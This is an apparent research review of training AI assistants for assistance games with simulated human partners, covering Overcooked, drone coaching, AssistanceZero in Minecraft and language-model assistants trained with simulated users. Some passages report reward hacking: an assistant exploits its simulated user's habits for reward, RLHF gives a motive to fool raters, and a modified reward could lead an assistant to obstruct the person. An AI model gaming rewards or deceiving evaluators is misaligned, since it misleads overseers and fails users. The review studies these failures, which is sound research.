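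One of these networks had no separate component for modelling its partner, while another also learned to predict what its partner would see and do. With the new training, the first network's success rate rose from 53% to 87%, and the second's rose from 50% to 70%. The choice of training partners seems to have mattered more than whether the network made explicit predictions. The comparison is rough, because each kind of network faced followers built with the same kind of network, and the predictions were learned rather than taken from a written model of people.

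In a study with 25 people, the new agent and its human partner delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for an existing method called PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate also rose over the five consecutive episodes people played with the new agent, but stayed flat with PACE. The two agents differ in their networks as well as their training, so it is unclear from this study how much of the advantage comes from training in levels.

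Choosing first works here because all three salads are worth the same. If the person privately wanted one of them, an agent that had learned to lead could push them into making another, and a cooperative person might go along. Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals for future work. An assistant for people with hidden goals would have to learn when to lead and when to wait, which it can't learn from partners who have no preference.

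### Assistants that change the person on purpose

An assistant that is sensitive to changes in a person's behaviour takes the new behaviour as given, even if the assistant caused it. For example, if an assistant does everything for someone until they forget how to do things themselves, continuing to do everything may be a best response to their helplessness.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, designed an assistant that helps people fly a simulated racing drone. It mixes their commands with those of an expert program, adjusting the mix from moment to moment. The assistant's reward depends on how well the learner would fly without help, while the researchers assume the learner cares about flying well now, with help. Because these rewards differ, this is not an assistance game.

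The coach trains with a simulated learner who follows a Boltzmann model whose $\beta$ rises with skill. Another hand-built model determines how skill changes. In this model, successes help beginners most, and failures help more when the learner is already fairly good. The program varies these learning rates between training episodes so that the coach meets different kinds of learner. In use, the coach estimates a person's skill from how quickly they fly through each gate. Training removes the need to write a coaching strategy, but it relies on assumptions about how people learn as well as how they act.

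Thirty-three people each practised for about 40 minutes with one of three coaches:

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to build skill | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Help fades on a fixed schedule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Intervenes as little as safety and the task allow | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

Wang and colleagues describe these as significant gains over the other coaches, but the p-values in the table compare each group with its own earlier performance. When the researchers compared the groups directly, the differences favoured the new coach but were not statistically significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16). With eleven people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also had no group that practised without a coach, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from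 practice alone.

Wang and colleagues argue that coaching needs separate rewards for the learner and the coach, but a shared reward can also lead an assistant to teach. In a version of the bandit experiment where the assistant could either choose an option itself or let the person choose, it learned to try the options first so that the person could see what reward each gave, then watch what the person chose, and finally take over. It taught the person only as much as it needed to in order to learn from them. The shared reward would favour lasting independence only if it included how well the person does after the assistant has gone.

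## Training against a human model fitted to real behaviour

Recordings of people are another source of training partners. Carroll and colleagues used them in Overcooked, where everyone knew the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues used them to train an assistant that has to infer the goal. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains the assistant by reinforcement learning alongside a simulated person, which they fitted to the moves of real players and then froze.

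### A house that only one player can see

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, played on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house laid over the grid. The assistant sees the grid and the person's actions, but not the blueprint. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, counting every cell and kind of block, though only a few are usually available at once. A round ends when the house is finished or after 1,500 steps.

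The goal $\theta$ is the blueprint. If $d(s, \theta)$ is the smallest number of blocks that the players still have to place or break, the shared reward for a step is

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A correct placement earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes.)

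There are about $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, too many for any program to store a probability for each, but the assistant has less to find out than this number suggests. The blueprints come from houses that people built in an earlier study, and houses share features such as floors, level walls and roofs. Once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant needs very little other information to dig it out, but it needs much more specific information to add decorations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant only on houses it hadn't seen in training.

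### Why ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the standard algorithm that failed in this game. The table shows the results with a simulated person who imitates human players. The last column is the assistant's correct work minus its mistakes.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
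| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Same, with extra training on which block to place | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO easily built houses when it could see the blueprint, so the difficulty came from the hidden goal. Suppose the blueprint has stone in a cell with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it empty. Placing stone there earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average. For an untrained assistant, $p$ is nearly always below one half, so the clearest lesson early in training is that placing and breaking blocks loses points. An assistant that learns this stops building and gets little practice at telling good placements from bad ones.

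The reward is also very noisy. Even when $p$ is 0.7, a sensible placement loses a point three times in ten. The shared reward varies with the person's moves too, which was one of the problems with LILA's independent networks. Rounds are long enough for a lot of this noise to build up.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes the noise that comes from the person, but it also changes the assistant's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this "could be dangerous", because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can act instead. The modified reward gives the assistant a point for placing a block that the person was about to place, which would gain it nothing under the shared reward. The assistant might gain more by standing in the person's way. The PPO assistants did so little that these tests can't show how likely such obstruction is.

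### Predicting the house and then planning

AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by using a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result of each move and the reward for it. In an assistance game, the result depends on the person's next move and the reward depends on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero has to predict both. Its recurrent network takes in the history $h$ and has four outputs:

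- $\pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)$, a probability for each of the assistant's moves.
- $\hat V^\phi(h)$, the discounted reward still to come.
- $\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h)$, the predicted blueprint, given as a probability for each kind of block in each cell.
- $\hat p^\phi(a^H \mid h)$, a probability for each move the person might make next.

(The symbol $\phi$ stands for the network's weights.) Before each move, the program simulates possible futures, 100 times during training:

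1. It picks the assistant's move with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a^R) + c\, \pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}.$$

$Q$ is the move's average return in the search so far, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried it. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the weight of this term.
2. It draws a move for the person from the predicted moves and works out the next state.
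3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprints.
4. It continues until it reaches a history it hasn't simulated before. There it uses $\hat V^\phi$ to estimate the rest of the return and updates the averages along the path.

The more often the search tried a move, the more likely the assistant is to make it.

In step 3, the prediction accounts for the move the simulated person has just made. If the person lays a row of planks, the predicted house should change accordingly. The best possible assistant would make the same calculation, sampling the person's move first and then revising the goal, but with exact probabilities instead of learned ones.

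The search also reduces noise without changing the objective. In this game, the reward is the sum of one part for the person's action and one for the assistant's. The assistant acts without seeing the person's simultaneous move, so the search can estimate the assistant's part from the prediction it had before that move, which leaves the average unchanged. The person's part still counts in full, so the assistant has no incentive to keep the person from building.

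Training minimises the following loss over the $n$ steps of a recorded round:

$$\begin{aligned} L(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[ &\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{search}}_t \,\Vert\, \pi^\phi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\hat V^\phi(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h_t) \\ &+ \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h_t) \,\Vert\, \hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p^\phi(a^H_t \mid h_t)\Big]. \end{aligned}$$

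The $\lambda$s are fixed or scheduled weights. The first term trains the network to choose the moves the search favoured, and the second trains it to predict $G_t$, the discounted reward that followed. The third trains it to predict the blueprint, which the program can check against the real one because it drew that itself. The fourth keeps the blueprint prediction close to $\hat p_t$, the prediction the network made when the program recorded the round. Without this term, the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. The fifth trains the network to predict the person's next move.

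The third term moves the predicted blueprint towards the belief given by Bayes' rule, using the simulated person as the human model and the training houses as the prior.

### Where the improvement came from

The assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training and let the network choose moves directly, so extra computation during use doesn't explain the result.

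Extra information during training doesn't seem to explain AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO either. Some PPO assistants were also trained to predict the blueprint, but the best one wasn't. The difference seems to come from using the prediction to plan. However, the published settings imply that AssistanceZero also trained on more steps, about 8.2 million, each with its own search, compared with 4.9 million for PPO without any search. More training might not have helped PPO much, since it mainly learned to leave the house alone.

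Memory was essential once training worked. In a separate comparison, AssistanceZero built 25.2% of the house with a recurrent network. Without one, its net contribution was −0.6%, meaning its mistakes slightly outweighed its help. Removing memory had slightly improved PPO's results.

The discount factor of 0.95 may have limited what the assistant learned. It makes a point earned 100 steps later worth only 0.6% of a point now, so the assistant had almost no reason to spend time finding out about parts of the house that it could help with much later.

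### Eight simulated people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They trained two by reinforcement learning to build houses alone, one with AlphaZero and one with PPO. The PPO training also included a bonus for randomness, which makes that model roughly a Boltzmann model. Three more were recurrent networks trained to imitate people, using data from 18 rounds played by five people. In half of the rounds the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player assisted. One network learned from the solo rounds, one from the assisted rounds and one from both.

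The last three models combine each imitation network with search, a method called piKL. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it because networks that imitate experts usually play worse than the experts do. If $\tau$ is the imitation network's policy, the search approximately finds the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

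The simulated player copies people when $\lambda$ is large and mostly pursues reward when it is small. In chess, a network trained to imitate players rated between 1900 and 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. The gain was smaller for weaker players, who presumably plan less far ahead.

The table shows how the Minecraft models compare with people. The prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual move.

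| Human model | Error, person alone | Error, person with assistant | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
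| piKL, assisted | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, an error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15% for the person's actual move, and 6.85 to about one in a thousand. A uniform guess over 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the PPO model predicted people's moves worse than a uniform guess. It must have given very high probabilities to moves that people didn't make. A model with more randomness would have scored better, and the paper describes tuning piKL to match people but doesn't describe doing the same for the PPO model. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the Boltzmann approach, though extra randomness alone seems unlikely to bring the error close to 2.

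The imitation networks predict single moves well but build too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that add up, as each mistake can lead the network into situations that its recordings don't cover. Adding search, as piKL does, brings the pace close to that of real people and makes predictions only slightly less accurate, so piKL matches people best overall. The designer still has to set the balance between reward and imitation by hand. The piKL model trained on both kinds of recording built 60% of the house in five minutes with more weight on reward, and 36% with more weight on imitation. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the setting in between, which gives 44%.

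For this model, search adds 0.09 to the error when people build alone, but 0.21 when they have an assistant. One likely reason is that the simulated person plans as though the other player will do nothing. Real people with an assistant may leave some of the work to it, or show it what they want. The model's planning is therefore literal, meaning it doesn't choose actions to inform the assistant, so any deliberate signals have to come from the part of the model that imitates people.

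Five people are a small sample, but the recurrent networks can represent some of the differences between them. Removing memory from the network trained on both kinds of recording raises its error from 1.89 to 2.13. A network with memory can detect during a round whether it is imitating a fast builder or a slow one. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) varies skill more directly by drawing a different $\lambda$ for each simulated player. It then trains an agent to respond to these players, keeping it close to the imitation policy so that it doesn't drift from human conventions.

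### Swapping the simulated people

To find out which human model produces the best assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight, for 100 rounds per pair. The table shows how many place and break actions the simulated person took. Each column is a human model that an assistant trained with. For imitation and piKL, the columns include only the models trained on both kinds of recording.

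| Test person | No assistant | PPO | AlphaZero | Imitation, both | piKL, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 389 | 401 | 434 | 529 | 450 |
| AlphaZero | 519 | 368 | 346 | 357 | 352 |
| Imitation, alone | 175 | 184 | 172 | 161 | 158 |
| Imitation, assisted | 191 | 187 | 186 | 159 | 168 |
| Imitation, both | 200 | 191 | 192 | 166 | 159 |
| piKL, alone | 237 | 229 | 209 | 199 | 182 |
| piKL, assisted | 246 | 225 | 218 | 213 | 182 |
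| piKL, both | 250 | 230 | 215 | 204 | 183 |
| Median | 241 | 227 | 212 | 201 | 182 |

The median share of the house completed was 87% without an assistant and between 84% and 89% with one, so these savings didn't come from leaving houses unfinished. The assistants trained with the other two piKL models had medians of 181 and 176 actions, so all three piKL models produced better assistants than the other models. The imitation network trained on both kinds of recording predicted people best but produced a less helpful assistant than piKL. Milli and Dragan similarly found that better predictions need not lead to better inferences.

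If we treat that piKL model as the real person, we can use the last row before the median to estimate how much training with the wrong partner reduces an assistant's benefit. An assistant trained with the piKL model saves 67 actions. One trained with the PPO model saves only 20, about 70% fewer, and one trained with the AlphaZero model saves 35.

Misreading the person is probably not the only cause. The AlphaZero-trained assistant helped even its own partner less than two other assistants did. That partner took 346 actions with it, but 319 and 316 with the assistants trained with the first two piKL models. The PPO partner took more actions with its own assistant than alone. Both partners build about 80% of the house in the first three minutes, which leaves an assistant little to practise on, so assistants trained with them may have learned less.

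Training on human data also does not ensure that an assistant helps every kind of person. The imitation-trained assistant increased the number of actions the PPO person took from 389 to 529. Six of the eight test people also derive from the same five players, so the median favours assistants trained on those players' data. The matrix is therefore better evidence about different ways of modelling those five players than about how well an assistant would work with someone new.

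### Sixteen people build houses

For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model fitted to both kinds of recording. They compared it with an assistant trained by imitation, much as developers train language models before reinforcement learning. The imitation assistant first learned to predict a builder's moves from 10,000 simulated rounds with the blueprints removed, then to copy the experienced player who had acted as assistant in the recordings. With a simulated person, it built 2.9% of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26%.

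Each of the sixteen participants received a different house and built it five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two trained assistants, and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. None of the assistants could see the blueprint, and the participants didn't know which one they were working with.

| Assistant | Helpfulness out of 5 (90% interval) |
|---|---|
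| Imitation-trained | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer place and break actions than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They were also impressed by how it responded to corrections. A video on Laidlaw and colleagues' project website shows an assistant that has built stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helps remove the others. Nobody programmed this response, but walls usually have level tops, so one broken block is good evidence that the neighbouring blocks should be removed too.

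The main measure counts blocks rather than time, so a participant who stood back and waited for the assistant would appear to have received a lot of help. Participants had also built the same house at least once before meeting any assistant, so they may have been more decisive than someone still working out what they want. The imitation-trained assistant is a weak baseline because it was trained on only nine recorded rounds of expert help.

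A bigger gap is that participants never worked with an assistant trained with one of the other human models. The study shows that the complete method can help real people with a hidden goal, but the evidence that the fitted human model was responsible comes only from the matrix, in which every person is simulated. Adding the AlphaZero-trained assistant as a fifth condition would have tested this directly.

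### What this means for joint training

AssistanceZero still uses implicit inference. When it assists someone, it doesn't use the piKL model, which affects its behaviour only through the network's weights. The designer's assumptions now enter through the choice of the five players, the houses and the balance between imitation and reward.

Partners that learn from reward alone, as LILA's did, often give bad results. But LILA's partner learned alongside its assistant, whereas the PPO and AlphaZero models learned to build alone. A partner trained jointly in Minecraft might learn to leave work for the assistant and to start with the most informative parts of the house, which would make it a better teacher than either model. It might also develop a code that no person would use, such as placing a block in a particular corner to request a tall roof. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train such a partner,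 so their evidence against joint training is indirect.

It would also be difficult, because an assistant that starts out placing blocks at random gets in its partner's way. The partner would probably learn to build quickly without it, which would give the assistant the same incentive to do nothing as it had under PPO.

### Reading the predicted house

A designer can read AssistanceZero's prediction of the goal, which isn't possible with an ordinary recurrent memory. At any moment, the network gives a probability for each kind of block in each cell, and a program could display these probabilities as a translucent house over the grid.

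The display wouldn't show whether the assistant has understood that a whole row of blocks belongs together. Suppose the walls are equally likely to be three or four blocks high. The network should then give every cell in the fourth row a probability of 50%, as it should if each cell independently had a 50% chance of containing a block. This doesn't affect the estimated reward of a move, because the distance to the blueprint is a sum over cells. The display also wouldn't show what kind of builder the person is, because the network has no output for that.

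The assistant's prediction of the house can help explain its moves when search is on, because the predicted house determines the estimated rewards and changing it can change what the assistant does. Without search, the network chooses moves through a separate output that may not agree with the prediction. The assistant performs equally well in both modes, so a designer who wants the prediction to guide its moves can keep search on. The evaluations used only 20 search simulations per move, which an ordinary graphics card can run in real time.

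If the assistant keeps predicting flat roofs for people who are building pitched ones, the designer can see the mistake but has to retrain the assistant to fix it.

### Later work

The theory published in 2026 doesn't yet cover games of this size. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues run in time polynomial in the numbers of goals and actions, which is efficient for a few hundred goals but impossible for $10^{400}$. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac require a separate signalling action for every goal, but a Minecraft player has only tens of thousands of actions. People can still show what kind of house they want, but only gradually, over many moves that each rule out some possibilities.

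*MindZero* (2026) studies this kind of gradual inference in a much smaller building game, where a person wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. The helper has to come up with possible goals by itself and revise them at every step, and its score depends on how much it speeds the person up. Waiting too long limits how much it can help, but committing to the wrong goal loses even more time. AssistanceZero can work on the parts that most of the likely houses share and leave the rest until it knows more, so it doesn't have to commit to one house.

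BlockAssist is a public demonstration based on AssistanceZero. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an assistant that retrains on a recording of each round its user completes. This might help it keep up with someone whose habits change, but the announcement gives no measurements. Retraining on assisted play could also distort the data. If the assistant always builds the roof, the new recordings will contain few examples of how the person builds one.

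## Language model assistants trained with simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with a proposal for training chatbots in the same way. A conversation becomes an assistance game if messages count as actions:

- The state is the conversation so far, and the players take turns until the person ends it.
- The goal $\theta$ is a written description of a task, which only the person sees.
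- A language model plays the person. It reads the description and an instruction to behave like someone who wants the task done. A designer could also train it on real chats.
- Another language model reads the description and the finished conversation, and gives a reward if the assistant did the task. In programming, the goal can instead be a set of tests that the code has to pass.

Chatbot developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards single replies that people rate highly. This discourages clarifying questions and gives the assistant a reason to fool its raters. In the proposed game, a clarifying question can earn a reward several messages later. The assistant gains nothing by fooling the simulated person, because the judge has access to the task. If the simulated person sees only some of the tests, the assistant also has a reason to fix bugs that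 person hasn't noticed. This reasoning assumes that the judge is hard to fool.

Researchers have built most of these parts, including simulated users trained on real chats and judges with access to a goal that the assistant can't see. The main exception is AssistanceZero's separate prediction of the goal. The trained assistants below don't output one, so any inference about a person's goal stays implicit.

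### Rewarding a reply for what it leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had already built an early version, *CollabLLM*, when the proposal appeared. The simulated person is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that stays fixed throughout. The assistant starts as Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and is trained on writing documents, writing code and solving maths problems.

The training scores each reply by where the conversation goes next. If the assistant sends reply $a^R$ after history $h$, its reward is

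$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, a^R)}\big[R^*(h, a^R, f; \theta)\big],$$

where $f$ is a possible continuation of at most $w$ further turns. The program estimates this average by letting the assistant and the simulated person play out several continuations. $R^*$ adds a score for achieving the goal to a judge's score for how engaging the conversation is, and subtracts a penalty for length.

In one example, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the assistant guesses the details and writes code that also removes punctuation and common words. In another, it asks what the user wants. Neither reply scores any points for the task at first, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the next two turns also count, the question gets a much higher score, because the user's answer leads to code that passes the tests.

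Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the better of two untrained versions, one of which was told to ask questions. Maths accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of code that passed its tests rose from 11% to 13%. On documents, a judge's rating of interactivity rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, but this is weaker evidence of better help because the training rewarded interactivity directly.

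The assistant may also have learned to ask for clarification too often. On questions it hadn't trained on, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but also in 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. By these figures, the trained assistant makes the right choice more often overall only if at least a third of questions are ambiguous.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a document with one of the three assistants. They report that training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Everyone had to exchange at least eight rounds of messages, so the study can't show how the assistant does with someone who wants a quick answer. Training used only one simulated person, so the study also can't show whether a more realistic one would have produced a better assistant.

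### A human model that nobody wrote

A language model that plays a user assigns a probability to every possible message, given the conversation and the goal. This makes it a human policy $\pi_H$ in the same sense as the Boltzmann formula, even though nobody wrote down its decision rule. The rule comes from the model's training text, its later training as an assistant, and a few lines of instructions. Training as an assistant prepares the model poorly for playing a user, because it favours clear, complete and helpful messages.

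An invented example shows how this can mislead an assistant. Suppose half of all users want a formal letter. Simulated users who want one mention it in their first message 90% of the time, but real users do so only 30% of the time. Nobody else mentions tone. When the first message doesn't mention tone, the probability that a simulated user wants a formal letter is 0.05/0.55, or 9%. For a real user it is 0.35/0.85, or 41%. If the penalty is 1 point for using the wrong tone and 0.2 for asking a question, an assistant trained with the simulated users won't ask, although it should ask real users.

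Simulated users say too much too early. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that real users convey 56% of their requirements in the first message, while two prompted models conveyed 70% to 77%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also found simulated users wordy, with short messages making up 15.3% of what people sent but only 1.0% of what GPT-4o sent when it played a customer.

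Simulated users also cooperate too readily. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated users by having them ask an assistant a quiz question. The assistant said it didn't know and asked them for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time. When the assistant suggested doing something else instead, GPT-4o stuck to its original request only 71% of the time.

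An assistant can learn to exploit the habits of its simulated user. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the assistant learned to ask whether the user wanted to add anything, which prompted the simulated user to reveal the next part of the hidden goal. The trick earned a high reward in training but failed on tasks that needed precise questions. Like the conventions in Overcooked, it depended on one particular training partner. The researchers then trained the assistant with a stricter simulated user.

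Language models prompted to play users are also too consistent. When the same tasks were repeated, conversations with GPT-4o as the user lasted between 4.0 and 5.4 turns, compared with 2.1 to 6.7 for a model trained on real user messages.

A prompted language model can also serve as an explicit human model. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses one to decide when a question is worth asking, and tests the assistant with a different simulated user from the one it consults. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated users to judge which of several goals, written in ordinary language, best fits a conversation. A designer can read these goals, but the probabilities assigned to them still depend on how well a language model imitates people.

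### Testing an assistant with more realistic users

Naous and colleagues trained their alternative simulated user, UserLM-8b, on nearly 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The model also receives a short summary of what the user wants, and it can end the conversation.

GPT-4o acted as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o as the user, and 57.4% with UserLM-8b as the user.

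Part of this drop may come from the simulated user rather than the assistant. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information the task needed, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't meet requirements it isn't given. UserLM-8b also often added demands, such as a particular name for a function. Gul and colleagues later found that, on other tasks, the same model conveyed 64% of the requirements, compared with 96% for real users. They warn that a simulated user that omits requirements can make an assistant appear to fail.

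Comparisons with people avoid this problem. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report results on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks:

| Who played the customer | Tasks the assistant completed |
|---|---|
| Real people | 63.6% |
| Three leading commercial models | 82.4% to 84.4% |
| Two small models with only general training | 47.6% and 48.7% |
| Models trained to imitate users | Within 10.3 points of real people |

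*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also found that most prompted models make the job easier, with success rates of up to 77.8%. But its figure for people, 63.6%, is the same as the other paper's, so the two papers probably use the same human conversations and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks and compared them with simulated users. Tests with simulated users overestimated the assistant's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an assistant trained with simulated users might serve these groups less well.

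### Training an assistant with more realistic users

These tests changed the user after the assistant had finished training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) changed the user during training and kept everything else the same. The Minecraft study made this kind of comparison only with simulated people.

Suh and colleagues trained four copies of a small assistant, each with a different simulated user. Three users were versions of one prompted model, and the fourth was the same model after training on real user messages. Each user knew a hidden goal, and a conversation lasted at most five exchanges. Two judges who also knew the goal gave the whole conversation a single score. The training method, GRPO, compares the scores of several conversations about the same task and makes the messages in the better ones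 more likely. Unlike CollabLLM's method, it doesn't estimate how much each reply contributed to the result, so a good question in a bad conversation becomes less likely too. Over many conversations, such errors should mostly cancel.

| Simulated user in training | Score with that user | Score with a new user trained on real messages | Success on real users' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 61.1 | 51.1% |
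| Prompted | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% |
| Prompted, with a real first message | 86.8 | 74.7 | 56.6% |
| Prompted, with varied personas | 83.8 | 76.8 | 57.7% |
| Trained on real messages | 82.5 | 82.8 | 61.5% |

The last column shows results on WildBench, a benchmark that gives the assistant the start of a real conversation and checks its next reply against a list of requirements. The assistants that scored highest in training scored lowest on WildBench. The training scores in the first column aren't fairly comparable, because cooperative users make high scores easier to get. A designer who relied only on those scores would have chosen the wrong simulated user.

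In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the plain prompted user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, even though training had raised that assistant's score with its own simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5. They preferred the assistant trained with the realistic user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the prompted user 57.3% of the time. Both preferences were statistically significant.

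This is good evidence that the choice of human model matters for implicit inference, although the advantage with human participants was modest. The participants never tried the assistant trained with varied personas, which did better than the plain version on WildBench, and they worked only on writing. On WildBench, training with the realistic simulated user helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding, where success depends less on understanding what someone wants.

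It's harder to say why the realistic user helped, because its messages are both more like real ones and more varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Adding personas to a prompted user made it more varied and improved the assistant, but less than training the user on real messages did. Using a larger model for the simulated user significantly improved the assistant when that model was trained on real messages, but not when it was prompted with personas. These results suggest that neither variety nor fluency alone is enough.

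### Building better simulated users

Phan and colleagues take the approach further. They trained a language model to simulate users, first on human conversations and then on conversations in which people had also reported why they sent each message. They then rewarded it for displaying 13 habits of real users, such as changing the requirements or refusing to clarify them. A model prompted to show a habit can exaggerate it, so the reward also depended on whether the behaviour seemed natural and came at a suitable point. Finally, they froze the simulated user and trained an assistant with it.

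With nine other simulated users on eight kinds of task, the assistant averaged 29.54 points, compared with 26.10 for one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and it did better with all nine. Some of these users were also models trained to imitate people, so the advantage wasn't limited to prompted models. However, no real people tested the assistants.

A further method, which they call coaching, gives the assistant more detailed feedback than one score per conversation. The simulated user writes down its private thoughts after each reply, and another model turns these thoughts into a note on how the assistant could have done better. A copy of the assistant reads the note and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its reply. Training then reinforces each word with the weight

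$$g = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid h, \text{note}) - \log \pi(y \mid h)]\big),$$

where $y$ is the word, $h$ stands for everything before it, $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ here sets how sharply the weight responds. Words that still look good in light of the note count for more. Coaching raised the average to 31.09.

It also makes the assistant depend more on the human model, because the notes are based on thoughts that a language model made up. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tries taking the reward itself from the simulated user instead of a separate judge. This could bring back the problem Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to avoid, since an assistant that fools the user would get a higher reward.

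Gul and colleagues concentrated on training the simulated user, rewarding it for conveying its whole task and for fooling a detector trained to tell simulated users from real ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. When they left the detector unchanged, the simulated user learned a narrow style that fooled it and became less natural by other measures. With the retrained detector, 46.2% of conversations were both complete and natural enough to count as valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulated user and 80.2% for real people.

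The test of naturalness was lenient, because a conversation passed if any one of three detectors classified it as real. A detector trained specifically on this simulated user gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. On tasks with seven requirements, only 13% of the simulated user's conversations were valid. Gul and colleagues didn't report training an assistant with this simulated user.

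Unlike LILA, none of these systems trains the user and the assistant together on a shared reward. When Gul and colleagues removed the reward for naturalness and trained the simulated user mainly to convey its task, the share of conversations that passed as natural fell from 68% to 42%. If the user and the assistant both learned from task success, they might drift even further from ordinary language.

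A fixed simulated user may behave realistically with one assistant but not with another. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of its tasks when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant restated the latest attempt. The user kept losing track of its earlier attempts, so an assistant trained with it might learn to repeat things that real people remember.

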